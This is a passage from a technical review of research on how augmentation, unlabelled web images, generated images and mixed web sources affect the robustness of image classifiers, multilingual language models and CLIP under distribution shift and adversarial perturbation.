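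### Flat minima and nearby images

More recently, Yoo and Yoon (2025) tried to explain when augmentation helps in general, rather than against a particular shift. Their theory, in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, starts from the idea of a *flat minimum*, a setting of a network's weights where small changes to them barely raise the loss. Researchers often associate flat minima with good performance on new data.

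The argument is that a small change to an input can have the same effect on a network's output as a small change to its weights. If an augmentation produces every possible small change to each image, training keeps the loss low for all of them, and so for the corresponding changes in the weights too. The network therefore ends up in a flatter minimum, which lowers the upper bound on its error under shift. This requires some of the altered images to be very close to the originals, so the argument doesn't cover augmentations that make only drastic changes.

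Yoo and Yoon tested this with five augmentations, including StyleAugment, which randomizes an image's artistic style, and PixMix, which blends images. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, 2.0% of AugMix images were within a small fixed distance of their originals. The share was 0.6% for RandAugment, 0.1% for PixMix and zero for DeepAugment and StyleAugment. The next table shows how much performance changed compared with no augmentation, in points on each test's own scale. Positive numbers are improvements.

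| Augmentation | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted ImageNet | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | +16.4 | 0.0 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| RandAugment | +12.5 | +2.5 | +3.6 | −0.8 |
| PixMix | +23.9 | +7.9 | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| DeepAugment | −3.3 | +12.7 | −15.4 | −23.5 |
| StyleAugment | −11.9 | −6.2 | +3.9 | −3.7 |

The results on corrupted CIFAR-100 support the theory, since the three augmentations that produce nearby images helped and the other two did harm. DeepAugment's results also support it to some extent. On ImageNet, where it does produce nearby images, it helped the most.

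Yoo and Yoon's results don't support their further claim that the benefit grows with the share of nearby images. On CIFAR-100, PixMix produced far fewer nearby images than AugMix but helped more. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had almost the same share, yet AugMix didn't change the score on corrupted images, while DeepAugment improved it by 12.7 points. StyleAugment produced no nearby images on CIFAR-100 and almost none on ImageNet, but it did best on PACS, where the images differ in artistic style.

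The exceptions make sense given the ceiling, which is the sum of three terms: the error on the augmented training data, half the divergence between the original training distribution and the target, and a term that shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider area around each image. The choice of augmentation doesn't change the divergence, so under the theory a randomized artistic style is no more relevant to cartoons than to camera noise.

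## Adversarial training with extra images: mismatch, wrong labels and model size

Robust self-training, described above as a way to recover ordinary accuracy, is mainly used to raise *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. The attacker may usually change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, which people barely notice. Researchers can vary the extra images, their labels and the size of the network separately, so it should be possible to distinguish the effects of mismatch, wrong labels and limited capacity, but few experiments have changed only one of the three.

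Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. Nobody can compute the worst possible alteration exactly, so attacks search for a bad one. A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, so robust accuracies are comparable only under the same attack. The best model trained in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) scored 63.7% against a quick attack called FGSM, 61.1% against a longer search and 56.3% against MultiTargeted, which tries to push each image toward every wrong class in turn.

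### Why robustness takes more data

In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple case in which ordinary classification is easy but robust classification is not. Each input consists of d measurements, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation σ. The classifier flips the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all n examples, and uses the result as its weights. It assigns an input to the first class if the weighted sum of the input's measurements is positive.

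Suppose d is a million, σ is 10 and the attacker can change each measurement by 0.2 (invented numbers). The table shows how many standard deviations the average input's score is from the wrong side. A negative value means the classifier gets most inputs wrong.

| Training examples | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 17.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 30.2 | 14.2 |

When trained on one example, the classifier gets almost all ordinary inputs right and almost all attacked ones wrong. Its weights contain the true pattern plus noise from the training example. On an ordinary input, the effects of this noise mostly cancel out over a million measurements. But an attacker who knows the weights can push every measurement in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. Training on more examples reduces the noise by averaging it out.

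The number of examples needed for robust classification grows roughly as ε²σ², where ε is the attack size and σ is the noise level. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise increase with the dimension d, so robust classification takes about ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, while ordinary classification still needs only one.

Real networks show a similar gap. Uesato and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that classified nearly all of its attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 46% of attacked test images. Its ordinary test accuracy was 87%. So it got 13% of the test images wrong without any attack, and a further 41% because an attack could change its prediction. In general,

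$$\text{robust error} \le \text{ordinary error} + \text{share of inputs whose prediction an attack can change}$$

The second term is usually larger, and measuring it doesn't require the correct label. This suggests that extra images could improve robustness even without labels.

### The pseudo-label method

Uesato and colleagues tested a method nearly the same as robust self-training. An ordinary base classifier pseudo-labels the extra images, and a new network trains adversarially on the original and extra images. Their best version also penalizes the network when altering an image changes the prediction.

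In the simple case above, they proved that one labelled example and about ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough to achieve a robust error of at most 1%. Up to a constant factor, that is as good as having labels for all of them. A classifier trained on the single labelled example is accurate on ordinary inputs, so most pseudo-labels are correct, and the unlabelled examples average out the noise.

The method came close to this on real images. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best existing method without extra data reached a robust accuracy of about 32%. Adding 32,000 more CIFAR-10 images without their labels raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images had their true labels. With only 1,000 labels, the method reached 47.7%.

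The team then replaced the 32,000 unlabelled images with images from the web. Robust accuracy was 48.6%, 16.2 points higher than with no extra data and 5.5 points lower than with the same number of CIFAR-10 images.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which people had picked and labelled the CIFAR-10 images. The team kept the results of searches for the ten class names, removed near-copies of test images, and ranked the rest by how confidently a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned them to the right class. That classifier was 96% accurate, far better than one could expect from training on 4,000 labels, so the experiment used more labelled data than its headline figure suggests.

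### When more web images did harm

There was much less room for improvement when training already used all of CIFAR-10's labelled training images. The next table compares networks of the same size. The first row is TRADES, an adversarial training method that uses only labelled images.

| Web images added | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
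| None | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

Adding 200,000 web images raised accuracy against the stronger attack by less than a point, while adding 500,000 lowered it by 3.6 points compared with adding none. Even the largest set seems to help slightly against FGSM, the weaker attack, so a team that tested only with FGSM would have missed the harm.

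Uesato and colleagues attribute the fall to mismatch, because a larger set includes lower-ranked web images, which are less likely to resemble CIFAR-10. This is plausible, but the largest set differed in other ways too. Some classes had fewer than 50,000 suitable images, so the team filled the gap with random duplicates. The networks also began to underfit, with low robust accuracy even on the training images, which suggests limited capacity. No one tested whether a larger network trained on the 500,000 images would avoid the harm. The first row is also an imperfect baseline, since other researchers trained that model with a somewhat different method.

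The number of images can't be the whole explanation, because the 500,000 unlabelled images in the self-training experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues raised ordinary accuracy by more than four points, whereas here it fell by more than six. The largest set did harm even though Uesato and colleagues gave outside data less weight by averaging the losses on labelled and web images separately before combining them. This is similar to the α = ½ weighting that removed the rise in error on PACS.

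### How far off-target images can be

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, tried to work out how much mismatch the method can tolerate. They extended the simple case to outside data in which each class's average input has moved. They measured mismatch as the larger of the two movements divided by the distance between the two outside classes. If each class has moved by 2 and the outside classes are 10 apart, the mismatch is 0.2.

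When the mismatch is below a constant that is at most 0.25, roughly ε²√d unlabelled outside examples are still enough, up to a logarithmic factor. When the mismatch is 0.5 or more, the robust error can be as high as 49%, according to the paper, which is hardly better than guessing.

The proof of this second result doesn't quite support it. In its example, the outside classes differ in a direction perpendicular to the one that separates the target classes, and the error of about 50% comes from testing the final classifier on *outside* inputs. The classifier's weights still point in the direction that separates the target classes, so it should work on target inputs. A better example might support the claim, but for now the evidence that very different images do harm comes from experiments.

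Deng and colleagues also argue that shifted data can be better than target data. An attacker can cancel any difference between the classes that is smaller than the attack, so a robust classifier should ignore small differences and put less weight on larger ones. Suppose the class averages are at ±5 on one feature and ±1.5 on another, with an attack of size 1. The most robust weights are then in proportion to 4 and 0.5. A classifier that simply averages its training data would learn these weights from outside data with class averages at ±4 and ±0.5, but not from target data. In this example, using the outside data increases the average distance from an error under attack by only about 1%. The classifier also does no adversarial training, which might teach a model to weight the features this way from target data.

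Outside data can also be useful when its classes are too different from the target's for pseudo-labels to work. For example, telling cats apart and telling dogs apart may both depend on the eyes and ears, even if the details differ. Deng and colleagues proposed using the outside data only to find out which features matter, then keeping only those features in the labelled target data. The formula for the number of labelled examples needed includes the square root of the number of features, which falls from 100 to 10 if only 100 of 10,000 features matter. They tested this only on simulated data.

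For their main experiment, the team built Cheap-10, a set of about 500,000 images from Bing searches such as "Scottish Fold cat" and "Renault automobile". It took only hours to collect. The predictions of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 matched the search category for 68% of the images. Adding the set with pseudo-labels gave a robust accuracy of 58.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.4% reported for TRADES without extra data.

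Half a million loosely selected web images helped here, whereas a similar number of more carefully filtered images reduced robustness against the strongest attack used by Uesato and colleagues. The choice of attack may explain part of this difference. Deng and colleagues used a 40-step search and didn't report results for a stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues' largest set also appeared to help until they tried MultiTargeted.

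In another experiment, Deng and colleagues varied the mismatch directly by adding four levels of random noise to the pixels of the extra images. The target was SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and the extra data was about half a million similar digits. The extra images improved robust accuracy at every level, but the improvement shrank as the noise increased.

This is one of the better tests of mismatch, because the underlying images and the training method stayed the same. But noise probably makes digits harder for the base classifier to recognize, so the noisier images may also have had more wrong pseudo-labels. Keeping the pseudo-labels from the clean images would have separated the effect of mismatch from the effect of wrong labels.

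### The same images can help or harm

Pseudo-labelling assigns every extra image to one of the target dataset's classes. This makes little sense when the target is CIFAR-10 and the extra images come from CIFAR-100, because photographs of apples, lamps and whales fit none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (Lee and Lee, 2022) compares pseudo-labelling with the paper's own method, BiaMAT, on several extra datasets. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a strong combination of four attacks.

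| Extra images | Pseudo-labels | BiaMAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 53.8% | 56.6% |
| 500,000 selected ImageNet images | 55.6% | – |

Adding CIFAR-100 images with pseudo-labels lowered robust accuracy by about three points, the clearest harm in any of these studies. Using the same images with BiaMAT raised robust accuracy by about a point and a half. The harm therefore came from combining these images with forced labels, and neither mismatch nor wrong labels alone explains it.

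Selection also helped pseudo-labelling. The last row uses only the ImageNet images that a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned most confidently to one of the ten classes. This subset gave nearly two points more than the whole of ImageNet, turning a slight loss into a gain.

BiaMAT first trains on the target data alone for a few rounds. It then splits the extra images in each batch by how confidently the network assigns them to any target class. Images above a threshold keep their own labels, such as "apple", and the network predicts these labels with a separate final layer. Images below the threshold get an *uninformative label*, which gives each of the ten target classes a probability of 10%.

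### Why uninformative labels can work

*Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) uses the distinction between robust and non-robust features to explain why training a network to be unsure about a whale can help even if it only has to classify cats and trucks. A robust feature, such as the shape of an ear, survives a small alteration of the image. A non-robust feature is a faint pattern that helps predict the label but can easily be reversed by an attacker. Earlier work had found that alterations designed on paintings or medical images could also fool ImageNet classifiers, which suggests that very different images share non-robust features.

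If a whale photograph contains some of the faint patterns that the network associates with "cat", an uninformative label teaches the network that those patterns don't indicate a cat. In a simple two-class model, Lee and colleagues calculated how strongly training on such images pushes each weight toward zero:

$$\text{robust feature: } \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{non-robust feature: } \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta+\lambda)$$

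Here λ is how far the attack can move a feature, and η is how strongly the non-robust features vary together in the extra images. With λ = 0.5 and η = 1, the extra images push down the weights on non-robust features three times as strongly as those on robust features. Because the extra images lower both sets of weights, training on the target images has to keep the robust features' weights up, and relying too heavily on the extra images could undo useful learning.

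Adding images from 80 Million Tiny Images with uninformative labels raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against AutoAttack from 48.3% to 50.0% with ordinary adversarial training and from 52.8% to 54.6% with TRADES. Digits, Simpsons characters and fashion photographs also helped, but were tested against only two simpler attacks. The largest improvement was on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where using the other 990 classes as extra data raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 48.3% to 53.8%.

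Part of the improvement may be specific to certain attacks. On CIFAR-10, the gain with ordinary adversarial training was 6.9 points against a standard gradient search but only 1.6 points against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different measure of success. Giving the extra images more influence increased robustness against the first attack but reduced it against the second. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a particular dataset will help.

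Lee and Lee ran a cleaner test of the explanation by changing only the labels. Without extra data, accuracy against AutoAttack was 48.5%. Adding CIFAR-100 images with their correct labels left it unchanged, while adding the same images with uninformative labels raised it to 49.9%. Places365 images gave 48.9% with their own labels and 49.2% with uninformative ones. ImageNet has more in common with CIFAR-10, and its images helped more with their own labels (50.3%) than with uninformative ones (49.8%). House numbers with their correct labels reduced accuracy to 47.4%, so correct labels don't prevent harm here, just as they didn't with augmentation. The differences are small, but their direction fits the idea that a network learns useful robust features from related images and distracting ones from unrelated images.

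### Two extra datasets and the size of the batch

Using two extra datasets isn't necessarily better than using one. Under BiaMAT with ordinary adversarial training, adding CIFAR-100 raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 48.53% to 50.08%, but adding SVHN as well lowered it to 49.88%.

That is still better than no extra data, so SVHN was harmful only compared with the best subset. The drop is 20 of the 10,000 test images, and training the same network again could easily change the result by that much. Against a gradient search, the drop was larger, from 55.9% to 54.6%. Combining ImageNet with Places365 also did worse than using ImageNet alone.

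Lee and Lee suggest that the cause is training on small batches, because if each step uses a fixed number of extra images, less useful ones take the place of more useful ones. They tested this without attacks by splitting the CIFAR-10 training images into a main set of 25,000 and two extra sets of 12,500 each, then adding noise to one of the extra sets. Each extra set improved accuracy on its own. Using both did worse than using only the clean one in batches of 128, but better in larger batches.

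So the same data, network and labels produced a loss or a gain depending on a training setting. De Silva and colleagues' weighting also worked only after they controlled how many target images went into each batch. It is therefore worth trying a larger or more balanced batch before discarding a dataset.

### How much wrong labels cost

Uesato and colleagues tested wrong labels more directly than anyone has tested mismatch in this setting. They used 4,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and 16,000 extra images, also from CIFAR-10, so there was no mismatch. They varied the share of wrong labels on the extra images either by replacing labels at random with other classes or by using pseudo-labels from base classifiers trained on between 500 and 20,000 images, with error rates from 48% down to 7%. The pseudo-label errors are more realistic because a weak classifier makes systematic mistakes,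 such as labelling many cats as dogs.

Robust accuracy hardly changed as random errors increased from 1% to 20% of the labels. With half the labels wrong, it fell by less than 10 points and was still 8 points above the best method without extra images. With the realistic errors, it stayed roughly constant up to an error rate of 23%. Even at 48%, the extra images raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points.

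Ordinary training was much more sensitive. For each additional percentage point of realistic label errors, ordinary accuracy fell by 0.78 points.

The team explains this using the two parts of robust error. A network trained on a cat image labeled "dog" learns the wrong class, but it still learns that small changes to the image shouldn't change its prediction. A version of their method that uses no pseudo-labels also improved robustness, which supports this explanation.

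The effect of wrong labels has been isolated well compared with the other mechanisms, and it is surprisingly small. This result depends on having 4,000 correct labels to teach the network the classes. It also applies only to robustness against small deliberate alterations, not to distribution shifts like those in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, where wrong labels did harm.

It also makes wrong labels an unlikely explanation for the 5.5 points lost by using web images instead of CIFAR-10 images. In the paper's appendix, the team says it suspects that label noise has little effect and that the shift in the images lowers performance, but it didn't check how many web images had wrong pseudo-labels.

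### Generated images

A developer can also train an image generator on the target data instead of searching the web for extra images. The generator can produce unlimited images, and any mismatch with the target data comes only from the generator's flaws. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used such images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* to study how robust accuracy depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of the generated images.

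Scaling laws of this type usually express a model's error as the sum of a term that shrinks as the network grows, a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, and a constant. Enlarging only the network or only the dataset eventually reduces the error very little, because the other term does not shrink. The formula can be used to decide how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger network and more images.

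Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier record-setting models had divided their computation badly. By following the scaling law, they beat the previous best result with 20% less training computation. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about 3 points above the previous record.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level by scaling alone would be impractical. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on attacked images, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining error may therefore be a flaw in the test. The predicted ceiling is less certain than the advice on dividing a budget, because it extrapolates far beyond any network the team trained.

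### Does a larger network benefit more?

Larger networks should gain more from extra images if limited capacity is why those images stop helping. Uesato and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 web images. Robust accuracy against the MultiTargeted attack was 53.4% with 34 layers, 55.0% with 70 and 56.3% with 106.

Going from 34 to 106 layers added about 3 points, while adding the web images to the smallest network added less than one. But the team didn't train the deeper networks without the web images. Depth might have helped just as much on CIFAR-10 alone, in which case the extra images would not explain the gain. Separating the two effects takes at least four results, from a small and a large network, each trained with and without the extra data.

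There is some indirect evidence that network capacity limits robustness. Networks trained on small labelled sets can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on their training images but fail on new ones because they have too little data. With the larger web sets, Uesato and colleagues saw low robust accuracy even on the training images. More data of any kind is unlikely to fix that, but a larger network might.

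### Multilingual pretraining as a test of capacity

Language models allow a cleaner test of capacity limits, because wrong labels play almost no part. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, so the correct answer is already in the text. Researchers can change the training mixture by adding other languages, then measure how well the model still predicts text in the original language. This test can show whether capacity limits are real, but it does not measure robustness, so it cannot show how much they matter for attacked images.

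Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models on over 250 languages. They varied model size (up to 45 million parameters), the amounts of text in the target language and in other languages, and how similar the languages were.

For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped. At best, it helped as much as adding 33% more text in the target language, and it helped more when the added languages had similar grammar. For languages with plenty of text, adding other languages consistently made the models worse. As more text was added, it began to harm the languages with little text too.

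The blood-test example showed the same rise and fall, and outside data also helped most there when target data was scarce. But that example had no limit on capacity, so the shape of the curve can't show which mechanism is responsible. Chang and colleagues consider limited capacity the likely cause in their experiments. This is plausible because all of their models were tiny by current standards, but for the same reason it's unclear whether larger models would be affected in the same way.

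Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *ATLAS*, with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They estimate that covering twice as many languages without losing performance requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 17% less text than before, because training on one language improves performance in others. The model has to be larger to fit all the languages, but an 18% increase is fairly modest for twice as many.

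## Image-text pretraining: what happens when web sources are mixed

CLIP learns from captions instead of a fixed set of labels. One network turns an image into an embedding, and another does the same for text. Training moves the embeddings of each image and its caption closer together, relative to those of unrelated images and captions. To use the model as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a broom", and picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the image's. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

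An easy way to get more captioned images for training is to add another website. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether this makes CLIP more robust. They measured effective robustness, which is accuracy under distribution shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. A model trained on two sources had lower effective robustness than one trained on the better source alone, and they concluded that mixing dilutes robustness. However, a model with lower effective robustness can still be more accurate under the shift.

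### Six sources and four shifts

The team collected captioned images from Flickr (YFCC), Common Crawl's archive of web pages (LAION), other web pages (Conceptual Captions), Reddit (RedCaps), Shutterstock and Wikipedia (WIT). Each source supplied between 5 and 15 million image-caption pairs. The standard test was ImageNet. The shifted tests were ImageNet-V2 (the re-collection), ImageNet-R (renditions), ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

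For each source, the team trained CLIP on different numbers of pairs and for different lengths of time, then plotted accuracy on a shifted test against accuracy on ImageNet. With both axes rescaled, models trained on the same source fall on a line, and more data from that source moves a model along it. A higher line means greater effective robustness.

Models trained on each of the six sources fell on the same line on ImageNet-V2, but they differed on the other tests. Shutterstock did best on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet. On renditions, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. Careful curation didn't guarantee robustness, since Wikipedia didn't consistently beat sources with minimal filtering.

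### Mixing two sources, then six

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, mixing two web sources produced robustness between that of each source alone, rather than combining their strengths on different shifts. They trained CLIP on 7.5 million YFCC pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs, and compared it with models trained on 15 million pairs from either source. The mixture's line lay between the other two, and varying the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

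Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as training on the 15-million-pair mixture. Both mixtures were about half YFCC, so their lines should match if only the composition of the data determines the line.

A model trained on an equal mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on each shift than a model trained on the best single source for that shift. The pattern also appeared in ordinary classifiers, which are trained on labels rather than captions. The robustness of classifiers trained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset called CINIC-10 fell between that of classifiers trained on each source alone.

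The team then combined models instead of data, training one CLIP model on YFCC and another on LAION and averaging the scores that the two gave to each class. The combined predictions fell on the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two sources. A developer can therefore estimate how a new source would change the line without retraining on everything, by training a model on that source alone and averaging its scores with the existing model's. This worked when the team added 5 million Conceptual Captions pairs to a mixture of YFCC and LAION.

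### Why a mixture falls in between

The paper explains these results with a two-class model whose classifier averages its training examples in the same way as the one Schmidt and colleagues studied. Call the *margin* the number of standard deviations by which the average test input's score is on the correct side. A larger margin means higher accuracy, and the slope of a source's line is the margin on the shifted test divided by the margin on the standard test:

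$$\text{slope} = \frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}$$

Here θ is the direction in which the classes differ in the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the corresponding directions in the standard and shifted tests. The cosine is 1 if two directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. Each ρ measures the size of the difference between the classes relative to the noise in that test. More data from one source doesn't change the line because the number of training examples multiplies both margins by the same factor, which cancels out of the formula.

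A classifier trained on a mixture learns a weighted average of the sources' directions. If the sources are equally noisy, each of its margins is the weighted average of the margins the sources would give separately at the same total size. The ratio of two of its margins therefore lies between the sources' own ratios, as long as each source does better than chance on the standard test.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two invented sources. With N examples, source A gives margins of 1.00 on the standard test and 0.60 on the shifted one, and source B gives 0.96 and 0.80. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the margins by √2.

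| Training data | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| N from A | 84.1% | 72.6% | 0.60 |
| N from B | 83.1% | 78.8% | 0.83 |
| N in total, half from each | 83.6% | 75.8% | 0.71 |
| N from A and N from B | 91.7% | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| 2N from B | 91.3% | 87.1% | 0.83 |

Suppose a developer already has N examples from B. Adding all of A dilutes the model's robustness, lowering the slope from 0.83 to 0.71, but raises accuracy under the shift by about five points. In this theory, adding an equal amount of A lowers that accuracy only if A's margin on the shifted test is less than about 41% of B's.

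### Which measure matters to a user

A user who needs accuracy under a particular shift should add source A, even though it dilutes effective robustness, if they have used all of source B and can train on more data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a source with less effective robustness might still raise absolute accuracy faster as it grows, and they leave this possibility for future work.

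Dilution lowers accuracy when the amount of training is fixed, as in the third row of the table, where examples from A replace examples from B. This situation is realistic for web data, because the largest LAION collection has 5 billion pairs, selected from about 50 billion candidates, and even 5 billion was more than most developers could train on. Effective robustness also helps compare sources with little compute, because small models show roughly where a source's line lies. Most of the team's experiments trained models on at most 15 million pairs, so their case for larger scales relies on earlier evidence that the lines continue.

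The comparison also depends on which test counts as standard. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on YFCC with models trained on ImageNet. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust on ImageNet-V2 when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models did when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to do worse on a standard test that doesn't match its training data. This lowers the accuracy predicted for it under shift, so its actual accuracy makes it look more robust.

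Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both standard tests. Most of the apparent differences shrank, including CLIP's advantage over ImageNet classifiers. In a similar comparison between models trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models' effective robustness on a re-collected CIFAR test fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues measured all six of their sources against ImageNet alone, so some of the differences between their lines may reflect how closely each source resembles ImageNet.

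### Adding a style that was missing

Sources can also differ in style, for example when one contains photographs and the other contains renditions such as drawings. In the 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, replacing some photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. Training on the mixture also gave higher accuracy than training on a random sample of LAION of the same size, by 1.2 points on renditions and 2.0 on photographs. The more photographs a training set had, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. According to the paper's text, the best overall ratio is one to three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption reverses this.

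However, partial coverage of a style can do harm. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on photographs of every class and varied which other styles they added, keeping the training sets similar in size. The table shows accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
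|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding four other styles, such as paintings and clip art, raised accuracy considerably, while adding sketches of other classes lowered it slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If the training sketches show only certain classes, the model can learn that sketches always belong to those classes, which is wrong for the tested ones. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them.

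This is good evidence for a spurious correlation like the one in the pooled X-rays, with style in place of the hospital. The replacement sketches came from another collection, though, so they may have helped for other reasons too. Greater variety didn't always help. Some added styles slightly lowered accuracy on the test style, and no mixture led to good results on Quickdraw, a set of very rough drawings.

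### Does CLIP's robustness come from test-like images?

CLIP may do well on sketches simply because its training data contains similar sketches. To test this, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test sketch, then removed every LAION image that was closer to the sketch. After this, no test sketch had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet.

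Removing the close matches, 8.3 million of about 200 million images, lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so they explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But the procedure left many sketches and paintings that were less similar to the test images. The 2024 study found that, after the same kind of pruning for six tests, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. When the researchers trained CLIP on photographs alone, it was around 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. This ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy, so some other difference between the datasets is unlikely to have caused the drop.

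The two results are compatible. CLIP doesn't need near-copies of the test images, but much of its accuracy on renditions depends on training on other renditions. It still recognizes some renditions when trained only on photographs.

Because the usual tests overlap with CLIP's training data, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) evaluates fine-tuned models on images less familiar to CLIP. A standard technique that forces a network's features to be the same in every domain did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because it made CLIP lose useful features from pretraining. On the least familiar datasets, methods that change only a few of the model's parameters did best.

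### When pretraining comes before fine-tuning

The source of the pretraining data may matter less if the developer fine-tunes the model on labelled data for a specific task. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues pretrained ordinary classifiers on various image collections, fine-tuned them on iWildCam's wildlife photographs, and tested them on photographs from new cameras.

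More pretraining data increased effective robustness. Pretraining on 25,000 images gave a clear improvement over no pretraining, even though the fine-tuning set had about 130,000. Pretraining on 5,000 made almost no difference. Finer labels also helped. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones reduced robustness slightly, and merging them into 17 reduced it further, but pretraining with only five broad classes was still better than no pretraining.

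Pretraining on images of objects gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on images of animals, even though the task was to identify animals. With the total number of images fixed, the number of classes made no difference either.

The appearance of the images mattered more. Natural images improved robustness far more than ten times as many synthetic fractals did, although the fractals still helped. Realistic images generated by Stable Diffusion were as effective as natural ones at 150,000 images but slightly less effective at a million.

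After fine-tuning, CLIP models fell on the same line as ImageNet-pretrained classifiers, whether their data came from YFCC, LAION or OpenAI's collection of 400 million pairs. So the benefit of more data seems to level off, and the differences between web sources that Nguyen and colleagues found in zero-shot use may not persist after fine-tuning. But almost all of this evidence comes from iWildCam. On fMoW, a satellite-image dataset, pretraining didn't produce a separate line.

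### Filtering the web

Filtering can also change a mixture's composition, by removing individual pairs instead of whole sources. LAION's creators used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to compare each image with its caption, and discarded pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues show that, in a simple two-class setting, filtering with a more robust model gives a slope between those of the unfiltered data and the filtering model.

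In practice, filtering can do better than this theory allows. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) list accuracies on ImageNet-Sketch of 49.4% for a LAION-trained CLIP and 42.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, although the two models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. The LAION model did worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult for ImageNet classifiers, with 21.6% against 31.4%. The content of the candidate pool evidently matters as well as the filter.

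Since 2023, researchers have compared filters on a benchmark called DataComp. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), every team filters the same pool of image-text pairs, trains CLIP with the same code and computing budget, and tests it on 38 tasks. This isolates the effect of the data better than comparing finished models does.

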